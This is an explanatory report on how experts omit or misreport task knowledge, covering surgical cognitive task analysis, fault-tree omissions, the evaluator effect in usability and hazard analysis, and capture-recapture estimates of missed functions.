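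Using different methods helps more than adding a third nurse of the same kind, because an observer may see what every nurse takes for granted. It still doesn't give a full count of the functions. Some experts' accounts of surgical procedures have had large omissions. To measure omissions, researchers need a task whose functions they can establish independently of the people they are questioning.

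## Experiments on what people leave out or misreport

Surgery comes close to providing such a task. Surgeons perform a given operation in much the same way, so researchers can combine several experts' accounts into a reference list and compare one surgeon's description with it. The list still comes from surgeons and will lack anything they all take for granted, but researchers can use it to estimate how much a surgeon leaves out.

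### Surgeons describing operations

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes an experiment on cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis. They drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps with the help of three more surgeons and checked which steps each expert had mentioned while teaching.

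| Type of step | Number on the list | Average share omitted while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13% of the actions. In the later interviews, they first recalled an average of 20 of the operation's 46 steps (44%) without help. When the interviewer prompted them, the average rose to 31 steps, which the researchers report as 66%.

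These averages are sensitive to small changes. The list contains only five decisions, so if one of the three experts had mentioned one more, the omission rate for decisions would have fallen by nearly seven percentage points.

About 15 steps stayed missing even after prompting, and the scores don't show why. The experts may have been unable to put those steps into words, the interviewer may not have asked about them, or the experts may not have performed them. Suppose the three surgeons behind the reference list share 31 steps and each adds five personal ones, for a total of 46. A fourth surgeon who uses the same 31 steps and five others of their own would score 31 out of 46, or 67%, without having forgotten anything. Real surgeons probably differ less than this, but ordinary differences in practice could still account for much of the missing third.

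Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, had earlier run a similar experiment on colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three surgeons teaching the procedure, then interviewed them with the recordings available. From the interviews they made a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decision points, and scored the recorded teaching against both.

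| Surgeon | Steps named | Steps explained | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others, and the percentages fit 16 better. A more serious problem is that the checklists came from the same three surgeons. At least one of them must have known each item, but the surgeon who failed to mention it may not have. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that other experts might have produced a different list, and that with only one analyst they couldn't check whether a second would have coded the interviews the same way.

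*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of asking surgeons to describe a procedure. Ten trauma surgeons described how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described it from memory, and five used visual aids and surgical instruments. The tenth, chosen at random, gave a cognitive task analysis interview, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting account. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, and the interview produced a much fuller description.

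Only one surgeon was interviewed, so we can't tell whether the method or the person made the difference, and picking that person at random doesn't solve the problem. If the researchers scored everybody against the account that the eleventh surgeon approved, the interviewed surgeon also had the advantage of supplying the answers.

### Where the 70% comes from

Writers on expertise often repeat that experts leave out 70% of what they know. Clark and colleagues report two different figures of about that size. Unaided surgeons omitted about 70% of decision steps, and the interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than free recall. A surgeon who recalls 30 items out of 100 has omitted 70%, but an account that is 70% more complete contains only 51 items.

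Some papers have also broadened the claim. *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) cites Clark and colleagues for the statement that experts omitted almost 70% of the information novices need. "Information" includes actions as well as decisions, and experts tend to omit fewer actions than decisions. In the cricothyrotomy experiment, the omissions add up to about 28 of the 46 steps, or 60%. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research* (Yates, Feldon and Clark) applies the figure only to decisions, but extends it to experts and complex tasks in general. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* (Riggle, Wadman and colleagues, 2013) states more cautiously that experienced doctors may omit 50% or more of the steps and decisions when they teach,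 and cites a paper by Sullivan's group as one of two sources.

Much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Yates worked on the shunt experiment, and Sullivan worked on both that and the colonoscopy experiment. The general idea predates these experiments and extends beyond surgery. In 1994, Chao and Salvendy measured how the share of knowledge an interviewer collects depends on the number of experts, for diagnosis, debugging and interpretation tasks. But the 70% figure for surgery comes from a handful of surgeons and a few decisions in particular operations, so an analyst who has listed 30 functions can't use it to conclude that the full list has 100.

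### Why experts leave things out

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice. Learners begin with declarative knowledge, or facts they can state. As they practise, they acquire procedural knowledge, which lets them act quickly without attending to each step. The steps blend together, and the expert has "literally lost access" to some of them. On this account, experts do not leave out decisions through carelessness or secrecy.

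The colonoscopy experiment gives this explanation some support. A teacher might simplify an operation to avoid overwhelming a beginner, so the researchers told the surgeons to be as thorough as possible. They repeated the instruction in a follow-up session and asked whether the surgeons had left anything out. All three surgeons were known as outstanding teachers, but they still did not describe everything. The audience seems to have made little difference in the cricothyrotomy experiment, where the experts described about 18 steps to a learner and 20 to an interviewer who had not yet begun to prompt them.

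Other results fit less well with the idea that experts lose access to the steps they leave out. Prompting recovered 11 steps on average, so the experts had not strictly lost access to those. Surgeons in the shunt experiment described more when they made heavy use of the simulation, perhaps because handling an instrument reminded them of what they do with it. Both findings suggest that some knowledge was available but went unreported because nothing had brought it to mind.

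The pattern of omissions also fits poorly with the idea that practice hides knowledge. If it did, experts should find it hardest to describe the movements they have repeated hundreds of times and easiest to state medical facts, but they omitted 71% of the clinical knowledge steps and 51% of the actions. They also explained how to perform very few of the actions, which could support the idea because automatic skill should show most there. However, a surgeon teaching with instruments in hand can demonstrate an action without explaining it, and a transcript will count the explanation as missing.

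The wording of the question may explain some of the remaining omissions. An expert asked to "describe the procedure" may list the actions in order without saying which patients are unsuitable for it. Even when told to "be thorough", experts must decide how much detail is enough. The colonoscopy checklist includes obtaining the patient's consent and making sure that the equipment works, which a surgeon could easily consider too obvious to mention.

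Medical researchers have another explanation, called encapsulation. As doctors gain experience, they group many details under a few broader concepts, so they may recall less detail about a case than advanced students do while understanding it better. According to *‘Tell me what you know’*, researchers who study encapsulation typically have people work through a case and then recall it, while others ask people to describe the typical picture of a disease. A doctor could easily give a sparse answer to one request and a detailed answer to the other.

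Some knowledge may never be stored as a memory of a particular event. Morozova and colleagues interviewed four liver transplant surgeons, who sometimes struggled to recall a specific situation. The surgeons explained that cases did not register in their memory when their skill had prevented a complication.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask surgeons with different amounts of practice differently worded questions. If automatic skill is the main cause, omissions should increase with practice whatever the wording. None of the three surgical experiments made that comparison. The answer would help an analyst choose a method. Asking a better question can fix a problem of wording, but the analyst may need to observe people or run experiments if they can't answer at all, as with the machine operators who relied on sound without knowing it.

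### Reasons that people give

When an interviewer replays a recording and an expert supplies a missing step, the expert may be remembering what they thought at the time, or may be watching themselves and working out what they must have thought. An answer worked out this way can be wrong even if it is complete and the expert is confident in it.

Better training does not prove that the experts' answers are right. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, report that people consistently learn more from lessons built on cognitive task analysis than from experts' unaided explanations. But they point out that earlier studies changed the lessons' design as well as the source of the content.

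*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the best-known case against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

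Nisbett and Wilson also cited a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging, and many soon thought of turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he asked how they had found the solution.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about its causes, not by observing their own thinking. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only heard a situation described tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it. These explanations are correct when the beliefs behind them happen to be correct. The hypothetical pharmacist who said she rang doctors back because of policy may therefore have been sincere, since any pharmacist would find that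 reason plausible whether or not it explained what she did.

The stocking study is a severe test of whether people can report the reasons for their choices, because the stockings were identical and shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of them. A nurse who moves a grey-faced patient up the queue has a good reason and may well be able to report it.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the wider argument. They argued that people can report what they are attending to if they do so during the task or immediately afterwards. Reports become unreliable when a researcher waits too long, asks about something the person never attended to, or asks for a general reason instead of a particular thought. Many of the failures Nisbett and Wilson had collected came from questions of these kinds.

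The two sides disagree less about experts than this exchange might suggest. Ericsson and Simon accepted that practice can make a process so automatic that its intermediate steps leave nothing to report. Their reply is mainly useful to an analyst as a guide to asking questions. The nurse can answer "What were you looking at just then?" with something they may have attended to, but may answer "Why do you move patients up the queue?" with a theory. The collection by Klein and colleagues includes a chapter by David Woods on using such methods outside the laboratory as "field experiments" that keep some of its rigour.

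### The weights that people state and the weights they use

Researchers can check how accurately people report the weight they give each cue. They fit a regression to people's decisions, as in the lens model, and compare its weights with the reported ones. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971 and found that people tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate their reliance on a few major ones.

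An invented example shows how this could mislead a designer. The triage nurse says that pulse, temperature, blood pressure and pain matter equally, so the stated weights are 0.25 each. The weights fitted to the nurse's decisions are 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. One patient has a pulse three standard deviations above normal and is otherwise average. Another is one standard deviation worse than normal on every cue.

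| | Score with fitted weights | Score with stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast pulse, otherwise average | 3 × 0.60 = 1.80 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Slightly abnormal on every cue | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The nurse would probably see the patient with the fast pulse first, but a system using the stated weights would put the other patient first. The analyst listed the right function and cues but misidentified how the cues combine.

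Experience may make people less aware of how they weight information. In 1972 Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman compared the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they used with the weights fitted to their judgements. The longer brokers had been in the business, the less accurately they described their own weights. This is consistent with the explanation that skills become automatic with practice, but the sample was small, and the more experienced brokers may have differed in other ways.

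Part of the gap may come from how the weights are measured. When two cues usually rise together, a regression can divide the weight between them in many ways that fit almost equally well, so a nurse whose stated weights disagree with the fitted ones isn't necessarily mistaken. People may also recognise weights they can't state. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty reported in 1989 that many participants who were poor at stating their own weights could pick them out from a set that included other people's. An analyst could therefore show the nurse several ways of ranking the same patients and ask which looks most like the nurse's own.

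### Branches missing from a fault tree

In the cases so far, the person who does the job has left something out or misreported it. The analyst who receives the account can, in principle, notice the omission or error.

The survey by Riggle and colleagues hints at how hard that is. They studied how doctors insert a central venous catheter, a tube placed in a large vein. From published lists and an interview with one expert, they compiled a list with at least six more steps than the literature contained, including using ultrasound to verify that the guide wire is in the vein. They then sent the list to other doctors, with questions about each step and blank spaces for any missing steps.

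Thirteen qualified doctors completed the survey. They supplied most of the 39 decision points on the final list but added no steps. The list of steps may already have been complete, or the doctors may have stopped looking for others because the list they were given seemed plausible.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) had tested that second possibility directly. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Their full tree for a car that won't start had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch covered all other problems.

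*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers, gives details of the experiment. One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a version with three of the six branches removed. The researchers asked all three groups to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. They warned the groups in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

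Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have assigned those branches' share of the delays to "all other problems". The researchers calculated the correct size of that category by adding up the estimates from people who saw the full tree. They repeated the test on professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

| Who estimated, and which branches were missing | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Share of the missing delays moved to "all other" |
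|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In the top row, for example, the missing branches had accounted for 46.8 − 7.8 = 39.0 points, but "all other" rose by only 6.2. The students assigned most of the remainder to the branches they could see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although nothing about the battery had changed.

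Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. In their data, the mechanics did a little better than this suggests. They moved 41% of the missing delays, while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. The size of this advantage is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. The mechanics still failed to allow for more than half of what was missing.

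The figures in the "should have been" column are other participants' opinions, not records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore measures only consistency between groups, but that is enough to show that people's estimates depend heavily on what the diagram includes.

In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A missing branch can therefore make the whole system look safer, as well as making the remaining branches look more important. The researchers also found that splitting one branch into two increased the number of failures people attributed to it. A function that an analyst has divided finely may therefore look riskier than an equally dangerous one listed on a single line.

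People might have good reasons for leaving "all other" so small. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people underestimate causes that don't readily come to mind. The second is ambiguity, since someone who can't find the ignition branch may reasonably count a faulty connection as a battery problem. The third is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and included everything important.

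To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and observed separately which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into categories. They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity added to the problem when the tree's designer couldn't eliminate it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree should contain, but none of the underestimation came from credibility, so telling reviewers to distrust the list probably won't be enough.

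If reviewers miss causes because those causes don't come to mind, an obvious remedy is to ask them to add branches before they judge the tree. This might help, since the surgeons described 11 more steps when an interviewer prompted them. But reviewers can add only what they think of, and they may then trust the longer tree too much. It would be better for them to write their own lists before they see the analyst's, as members of an expert panel can before a discussion.

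Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, suggests that experienced reviewers probably judge whether a fault tree is complete by comparing it with complete and incomplete trees they have seen before, and looking for familiar patterns of omission. They can be good at this, but they may miss an unfamiliar kind of omission. Strigini adds that people learn such judgement only if they see many cases and find out which of their answers were right. Reviewers of function lists seldom find out, because if no accident follows, nobody tells them that the list was missing something.

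### From operations and cars to judgement tasks

The percentages from surgery don't apply to functions, because the researchers counted steps. Several steps can serve one function, so a surgeon might omit half of the steps but still mention at least one for each function. An analyst who asks what each step is for could then identify every function. But an analyst can also record a step and miss one of its functions, as with the pharmacist's read-back.

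Operations also follow a more settled course than most judgement tasks. Riggle and colleagues chose a simplified interview method because many medical procedures, as they describe them, are linear, with few alternatives at each point, and a doctor whose action fails often just tries again. A triage nurse doesn't follow a set sequence that three colleagues could combine into a list of 46 steps, so researchers would find it much harder to say what the nurse had left out.

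There is still reason to expect omissions in judgement tasks to be at least as serious. In the cricothyrotomy experiment, experts omitted a larger share of decisions than of actions, and each of the three colonoscopy surgeons described a smaller share of the decision points than of the steps. A task that consists largely of decisions has more of what people seem to find hardest to describe, and fewer visible actions to jog an expert's memory or catch an observer's attention. This is an inference from small experiments on other kinds of work, and they don't support a numerical estimate for judgement tasks.

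The fault-tree result probably applies more directly, because it concerns people looking at somebody else's list, as reviewers do. The hospital manager who reads the invented task analysis of the triage desk sees four sensible operations that end when a doctor calls the patient. The list doesn't include the "all other problems" branch that the students had. But the students answered questions about a familiar machine with nothing at stake, while a hazard analysis team can spend weeks on a system, consult specialists and argue.

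Even specialists with time to think have sometimes missed dangers, and Slovic and colleagues collected examples. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, designers had provided five emergency core cooling systems, but the electrical cables for the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. The researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases are weak evidence of how often such teams miss a branch. Still, the people involved knew far more about their systems than a student knows about a car.

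## Comparisons of analysts and methods on the same task

An analyst who works alone can't tell how much of their list of functions reflects the task and how much reflects their own habits. Researchers can find out by giving one case to several people, or applying several methods to it, and comparing the results. Most of these comparisons concern usability problems, errors or hazards, not functions, but the work is similar because someone examines a system and records what they find without a list of correct answers.

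### The evaluator effect

Different analysts who use the same method on the same case tend to find different problems, which software researchers call the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed 11 studies of three ways to find problems in a user interface: the cognitive walkthrough, watching users think aloud, and heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators compare the interface with principles of good design. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators disagreed with each other, as novices did, and they disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

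These percentages measure "any-two agreement", which is the number of problems that both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one of them found. If one analyst lists 12 functions and another lists 10, with 6 in common, they list 16 different functions in total and their agreement is 6/16, or 37.5%. With more than two analysts, researchers average the figure over all pairs.

Sauro later collected 33 such results in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* and found a median of 27%. The lowest, 4%, came from a study of four teams evaluating a desktop calendar. The teams reported 162 problems in total, and only one appeared in all four teams' reports.

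Agreement was higher in studies where every evaluator watched the same users. Sauro gives a median of 59% for these studies, based on nine results, but his table marks ten, and their median is about 50%. The median of the other 23 is 17%. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise because evaluators have watched different events, before they interpret anything. Two analysts who visit the triage desk on different evenings should expect their lists to differ for this reason alone. They would probably agree more if they studied the same recording, but both would miss anything that happened off camera.

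Evaluators disagree even when they follow a fixed procedure. Sauro's table lists 17% agreement for *The evaluator effect during first-time use of the cognitive walkthrough technique* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 1999) and 6% for *A Tale of Two Critics* (Jacobsen and John, 1999), which also concerns the walkthrough. First-time users may improve with practice, but the 2003 review still found this much disagreement notable for such a strict procedure.

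The review traces the disagreement to vagueness in how people apply the methods. When the goals are vague, evaluators choose different scenarios. When the procedure is vague, they anchor on an early idea, which influences everything they look at later. When the definition of a problem is vague, they can accept almost anything as one. Analysts can reduce all three by agreeing in advance on the purpose of the analysis, the cases to examine and what counts as a function.

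*The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) reports the best-known experiment on the effect. Four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped test sessions and found 93 different problems between them. All four found 20% of the problems, while 46% appeared on only one evaluator's list. The evaluators agreed more on severe problems, but 22% of those still appeared on only one list.

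More recent work has produced similar figures. In an analysis described in *Does Thinking Aloud Reduce the Evaluator Effect?*, by the usability research firm MeasuringU, four evaluators coded 16 videos of people thinking aloud and found 38 problems, with an average agreement of 41%. In a separate MeasuringU comparison, evaluators found 36% to 50% more problems in videos of people thinking aloud than in videos of people working silently.

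All these percentages depend on how someone decides whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. Sauro found that only one of the studies had defined how to decide this. If one analyst writes "to notice that a waiting patient is worse" and another writes "to keep an eye on the room", a lenient judge will count one shared function and a strict judge will count two.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee a good list, because two analysts who share a blind spot can agree perfectly. In *Metaphors of human thinking*, Frøkjær and Hornbæk (2008) compared several ways of evaluating interfaces and found that a technique based on such metaphors identified more problems than the cognitive walkthrough. Yet Sauro's table gives only 9% agreement for evaluators using the metaphor-based technique. Sauro points out that evaluators with different perspectives find more problems between them.

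### Hits, misses and false alarms

To measure accuracy, researchers need something to compare the analyst's list with. For error prediction methods such as SHERPA, they can watch people do the task and record the errors. A predicted error is a hit if it occurs and a false alarm if it doesn't. A possible error that the analyst didn't predict is a miss if it occurs and a correct rejection if it doesn't.

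Suppose a method's error types, applied to every step of a task, give 100 possible errors. The analyst predicts 25 of them. Observers see 20, including 12 that the analyst predicted.

| | Occurred | Did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | 12 hits | 13 false alarms |
| **Not predicted** | 8 misses | 67 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the false alarm rate is 13/80, or about 16%. Some studies combine the four counts in the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing:

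(12 × 67 − 13 × 8) / √(25 × 20 × 80 × 75) ≈ 0.40.

The four numbers under the root are the totals of the table's rows and columns.

Sujan and colleagues cite a 1998 review by Kirwan as evidence that SHERPA has good reliability and validity. Comparable figures for HTA alone are hard to find, which matters because SHERPA starts from an HTA. If researchers give every analyst the same HTA, they measure how well analysts predict errors in the listed steps, but not how often they would have left a step out.

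The false alarm rate can also mislead. If observers watch for only a week, they will probably miss an error that happens once a year, and the study will count the prediction of that error as a false alarm. A hazard analyst would still want it on the list. The rate also depends on how many possible errors the researchers include. If they added 100 absurd errors that nobody would predict, the false alarm rate in the example would fall from 16% to 7%, even though the analyst's predictions were the same.

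### Pooling several analyses

If analysts miss different things, combining their lists should help. *Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) tested this on an approach and landing task. It compared the Human Error Template, a method for predicting errors that cockpit design encourages, with three other methods, and also pooled the predictions of analysts who had used different methods. The pooled predictions were more sensitive than those from any of the three other methods alone, but not more than those from the template. Pooling can therefore make up for a mediocre method, but a single method designed for the task may do as well as pooling.

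Pooling adds false alarms as well as hits. Suppose a second analyst in the example raises the combined total to 16 hits and 20 false alarms. The hit rate rises from 60% to 80%, and the false alarm rate from 16% to 25%. The Matthews coefficient rises to 0.46, so the combined list is better on that measure, but it leaves 36 predictions to investigate instead of 25.

For hazard analysis, the extra work is usually worthwhile. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode asked two groups to use that method, known as Net-HARMS, to identify risks across a whole work system. They compared the results with an analysis that two of the researchers had done and specialists had reviewed. Individuals did poorly in both groups, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's analyses. Risks that participants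 identified but the researchers' analysis didn't include counted as false alarms. Other specialists then looked at these and concluded that some might be credible.

### Whether one method is better than another

Differences between analysts, known as the evaluator effect, can distort comparisons of methods. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared Net-HARMS, FRAM, STPA and EAST-BL, a method that examines what happens when links in a work system break, using a hypothetical workplace and a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and Matthews coefficient. But each of the four analysts used only one method, so the result could equally mean that the best analyst happened to be using STPA.

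Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested three of those methods, leaving out FRAM, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. STPA again identified the most risks, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. All three had weak to moderate reliability and validity. The study measured intra-rater reliability, meaning how closely analysts reproduce their own results when they repeat the analysis. Agreement between different analysts is unlikely to be much better.

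*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, a later study by the same group (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues), compared three methods for explaining accidents and again found no meaningful difference in intra-rater reliability. Salmon's *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists the lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the long-standing problems of methods that examine whole work systems. On the present evidence, an analyst has better reason to spend a limited budget on a second person than on finding the best of these methods.

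In *Toward the translation of systems thinking methods in patient safety practice*, Salmon, King and colleagues tested two of the methods in healthcare and called for training programmes, better support materials and changes to make the methods easier to use.

### Comparisons of hazard lists

In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. He examined how complete a risk analysis procedure was in practice while a chemical plant was being built and run. An analyst of a judgement task can apply his advice by recording, for example, that nobody has studied night shifts, so that readers know where the list of functions is most likely to have gaps.

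*Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, summarises experiments in which Suokas used three measures to compare hazard identification techniques on industrial systems.

- Reliability is the share of all the hazards found in the experiment that one person or team found.
- Coverage is the share that a method found of the hazards it was meant to look for.
- Validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method also identified.

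For HAZOP, reliability reached 100% in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the lasting conditions behind them. Coverage was 89% and validity 71%. The lower validity is a reason for caution about reliability and coverage, because both are calculated from a total that includes only hazards somebody in the experiment found. Accident reports add hazards that nobody found, but they omit those that haven't yet caused an accident.

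In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysts missed over 40% of the hazards in one part of the system.

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual chance to compare professional teams at work, because two companies were competing for a British Ministry of Defence contract to supply equipment for a vehicle or other mobile platform on land. Both companies worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. Each recorded about 350 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through the assessment, and a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, compared them again at the end.

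| | Halfway, with proposed extras | Halfway, basic system | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Company 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Any-two agreement | 34% | 39% | 76% |

The agreement figures are calculated from the rows above. The extras were improvements that the customer considered and later abandoned. Company 1 listed one more hazard for them and company 2 listed seven more, but the number of shared hazards stayed at 22, so the companies seem to have agreed on none of the new features' hazards. The numbers are small, but they are discouraging for anyone analysing an unfamiliar kind of system.

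Some of the hazards that only one company listed were ordinary, such as excessive vibration (company 1) and inadequate ventilation (company 2). Caseley and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differences between the two designs, but they also report that the Ministry told the winning company about some of its possible omissions.

Matching the entries required judgement. Company 1 listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, while company 2 wrote only "Human error". An auditor can reasonably match these entries, but "Human error" is almost useless to a designer, as is "sensemaking" in a list of functions.

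The companies gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards that both identified. Their ratings differed by one level on seven hazards, by two levels on three, and by three levels on the remaining two, which one company called negligible and the other catastrophic. The differences often had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials.

### Estimating what both teams missed

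Caseley and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate fish populations, to estimate how many hazards neither company had found. By the end of the assessment, one company had found 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 46.9. The companies had found 46 between them, so by this estimate they had missed only about one.

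The same calculation for the basic system, halfway through, had given 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5. The estimated total fell by about 20 while the companies were still working on the same equipment. They may have merged duplicate entries or removed hazards by changing their designs, and the auditor who did the final comparison may have matched entries more generously. But the estimate would also fall if either company had dropped real hazards that the other had not listed. Caseley and colleagues treat the rise in agreement as a possible sign that the process had matured, which is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

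They also count the shared requirements, the shared standard and the similar staff as reasons for confidence. These similarities make the comparison fairer, but they also make it more likely that the two companies overlooked the same things, which the calculation can't detect.

An example with functions shows how large that error can be. Suppose that two teams analyse the triage desk. One lists 40 functions and the other lists 30, with 24 in common. They have found 46 different functions, and the estimated total is

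40 × 30 / 24 = 50,

which suggests that only about four are missing.

Now suppose that the desk really has 100 functions, 40 of them obvious and 60 dependent on tacit knowledge. The first team finds 34 of the obvious functions and 6 of the tacit ones. The second finds 28 and 2. If the teams work independently within each group, the expected number of shared functions is

34 × 28 / 40 + 6 × 2 / 60 = 23.8 + 0.2 = 24.

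The teams would see the same counts as before and calculate the same total of 50, but 54 functions would be missing instead of four. As with the two nurses' lists, the calculation fails because everybody finds the same functions easily.

The size of the error follows from how strongly the teams' chances of finding each function rise and fall together. Let N be the true number of functions, a and b the average chances that the two teams find a function, and c the covariance between their chances across all the functions. The expected overlap is N(ab + c), and dividing the expected lengths of the lists, Na and Nb, into the formula gives an estimate of roughly

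N / (1 + c/ab).

In the example, a = 0.4, b = 0.3 and c = 0.12, so c/ab = 1 and the estimate is half the true total. If c is zero, the estimate is about right. If each team finds mainly what the other overlooks, c is negative and the estimate is too high. For two nurses from the same ward, c will nearly always be positive, so an analyst should treat their result as a minimum. An estimate of 30 missing functions is still a strong reason to continue looking.

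### How many analysts are enough

A related formula gives the share of functions that a group will find. If each analyst has a chance p of finding any given function, the chance of missing it is 1 − p. If n analysts work independently, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so together they should find a share of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which individual evaluators found between 20% and 51% of the problems, and combined lists did rather well with only three to five people. How well depends heavily on p, the share each person finds. By the formula, three people who each find 20% should find 49% together, while five who each find 51% should find 97%. Five people reach 85% only if p is about 0.32 or more, so the usability specialists' rule of thumb that five test users are enough also depends on p.

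Identifying the decisions in a task may take more people. In the cricothyrotomy experiment, surgeons who were teaching mentioned 27% of the decision steps on average. With p = 0.27, five surgeons would cover 79% of the decisions and ten would cover 96%. The experiment was very small, so these results illustrate the formula and are not a guide to how many people to recruit.

Researchers can also easily overestimate p, because they usually don't know the true total and instead divide each person's count by the number the whole group found. As Sauro notes, a lone evaluator then always scores 100%, and two evaluators can't average less than 50%. Suppose two analysts each list 15 functions and have none in common. Each has found half of the group's 30, and putting p = 0.5 into the formula suggests they have covered 75% of the task, but the complete lack of overlap suggests they have covered far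 less.

The experiment with 93 usability problems checks the formula's assumptions. Userfocus's *If I mentioned the ‘observer effect’ in usability testing* reports that each of the four evaluators found about half of the problems. A p of about 0.46 would produce that result if every problem had been equally easy to find.

| | Expected if all problems were equally easy | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Found by all four evaluators | 5% | 20% |
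| Found by only one | 32% | 46% |

Both percentages are well above what the formula predicts, most likely because some problems were obvious to everybody and others were hard for anybody to see. With p = 0.46, the four evaluators should have missed only about nine further problems, but they probably missed more if many problems were hard to see.

Blind spots that all analysts share limit how many functions a group can find. In the table below, each analyst finds 40% of the functions on average. The middle column assumes that every function is equally easy to find. The right-hand column assumes that a fifth of the functions are impossible for any analyst to find, and that each analyst has a 50% chance of finding each of the others.

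| Analysts | Equally easy functions | A fifth hidden from everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 5 | 92% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 99% | 79.9% |

With one or two analysts, the two columns are so similar that the analysts could hardly tell which applied to them. By the tenth analyst, almost no new functions appear in either column, but the right column is still missing a fifth of the list. A team that stops when new analysts add nothing has found what analysts like these can find, but its list may still be incomplete.

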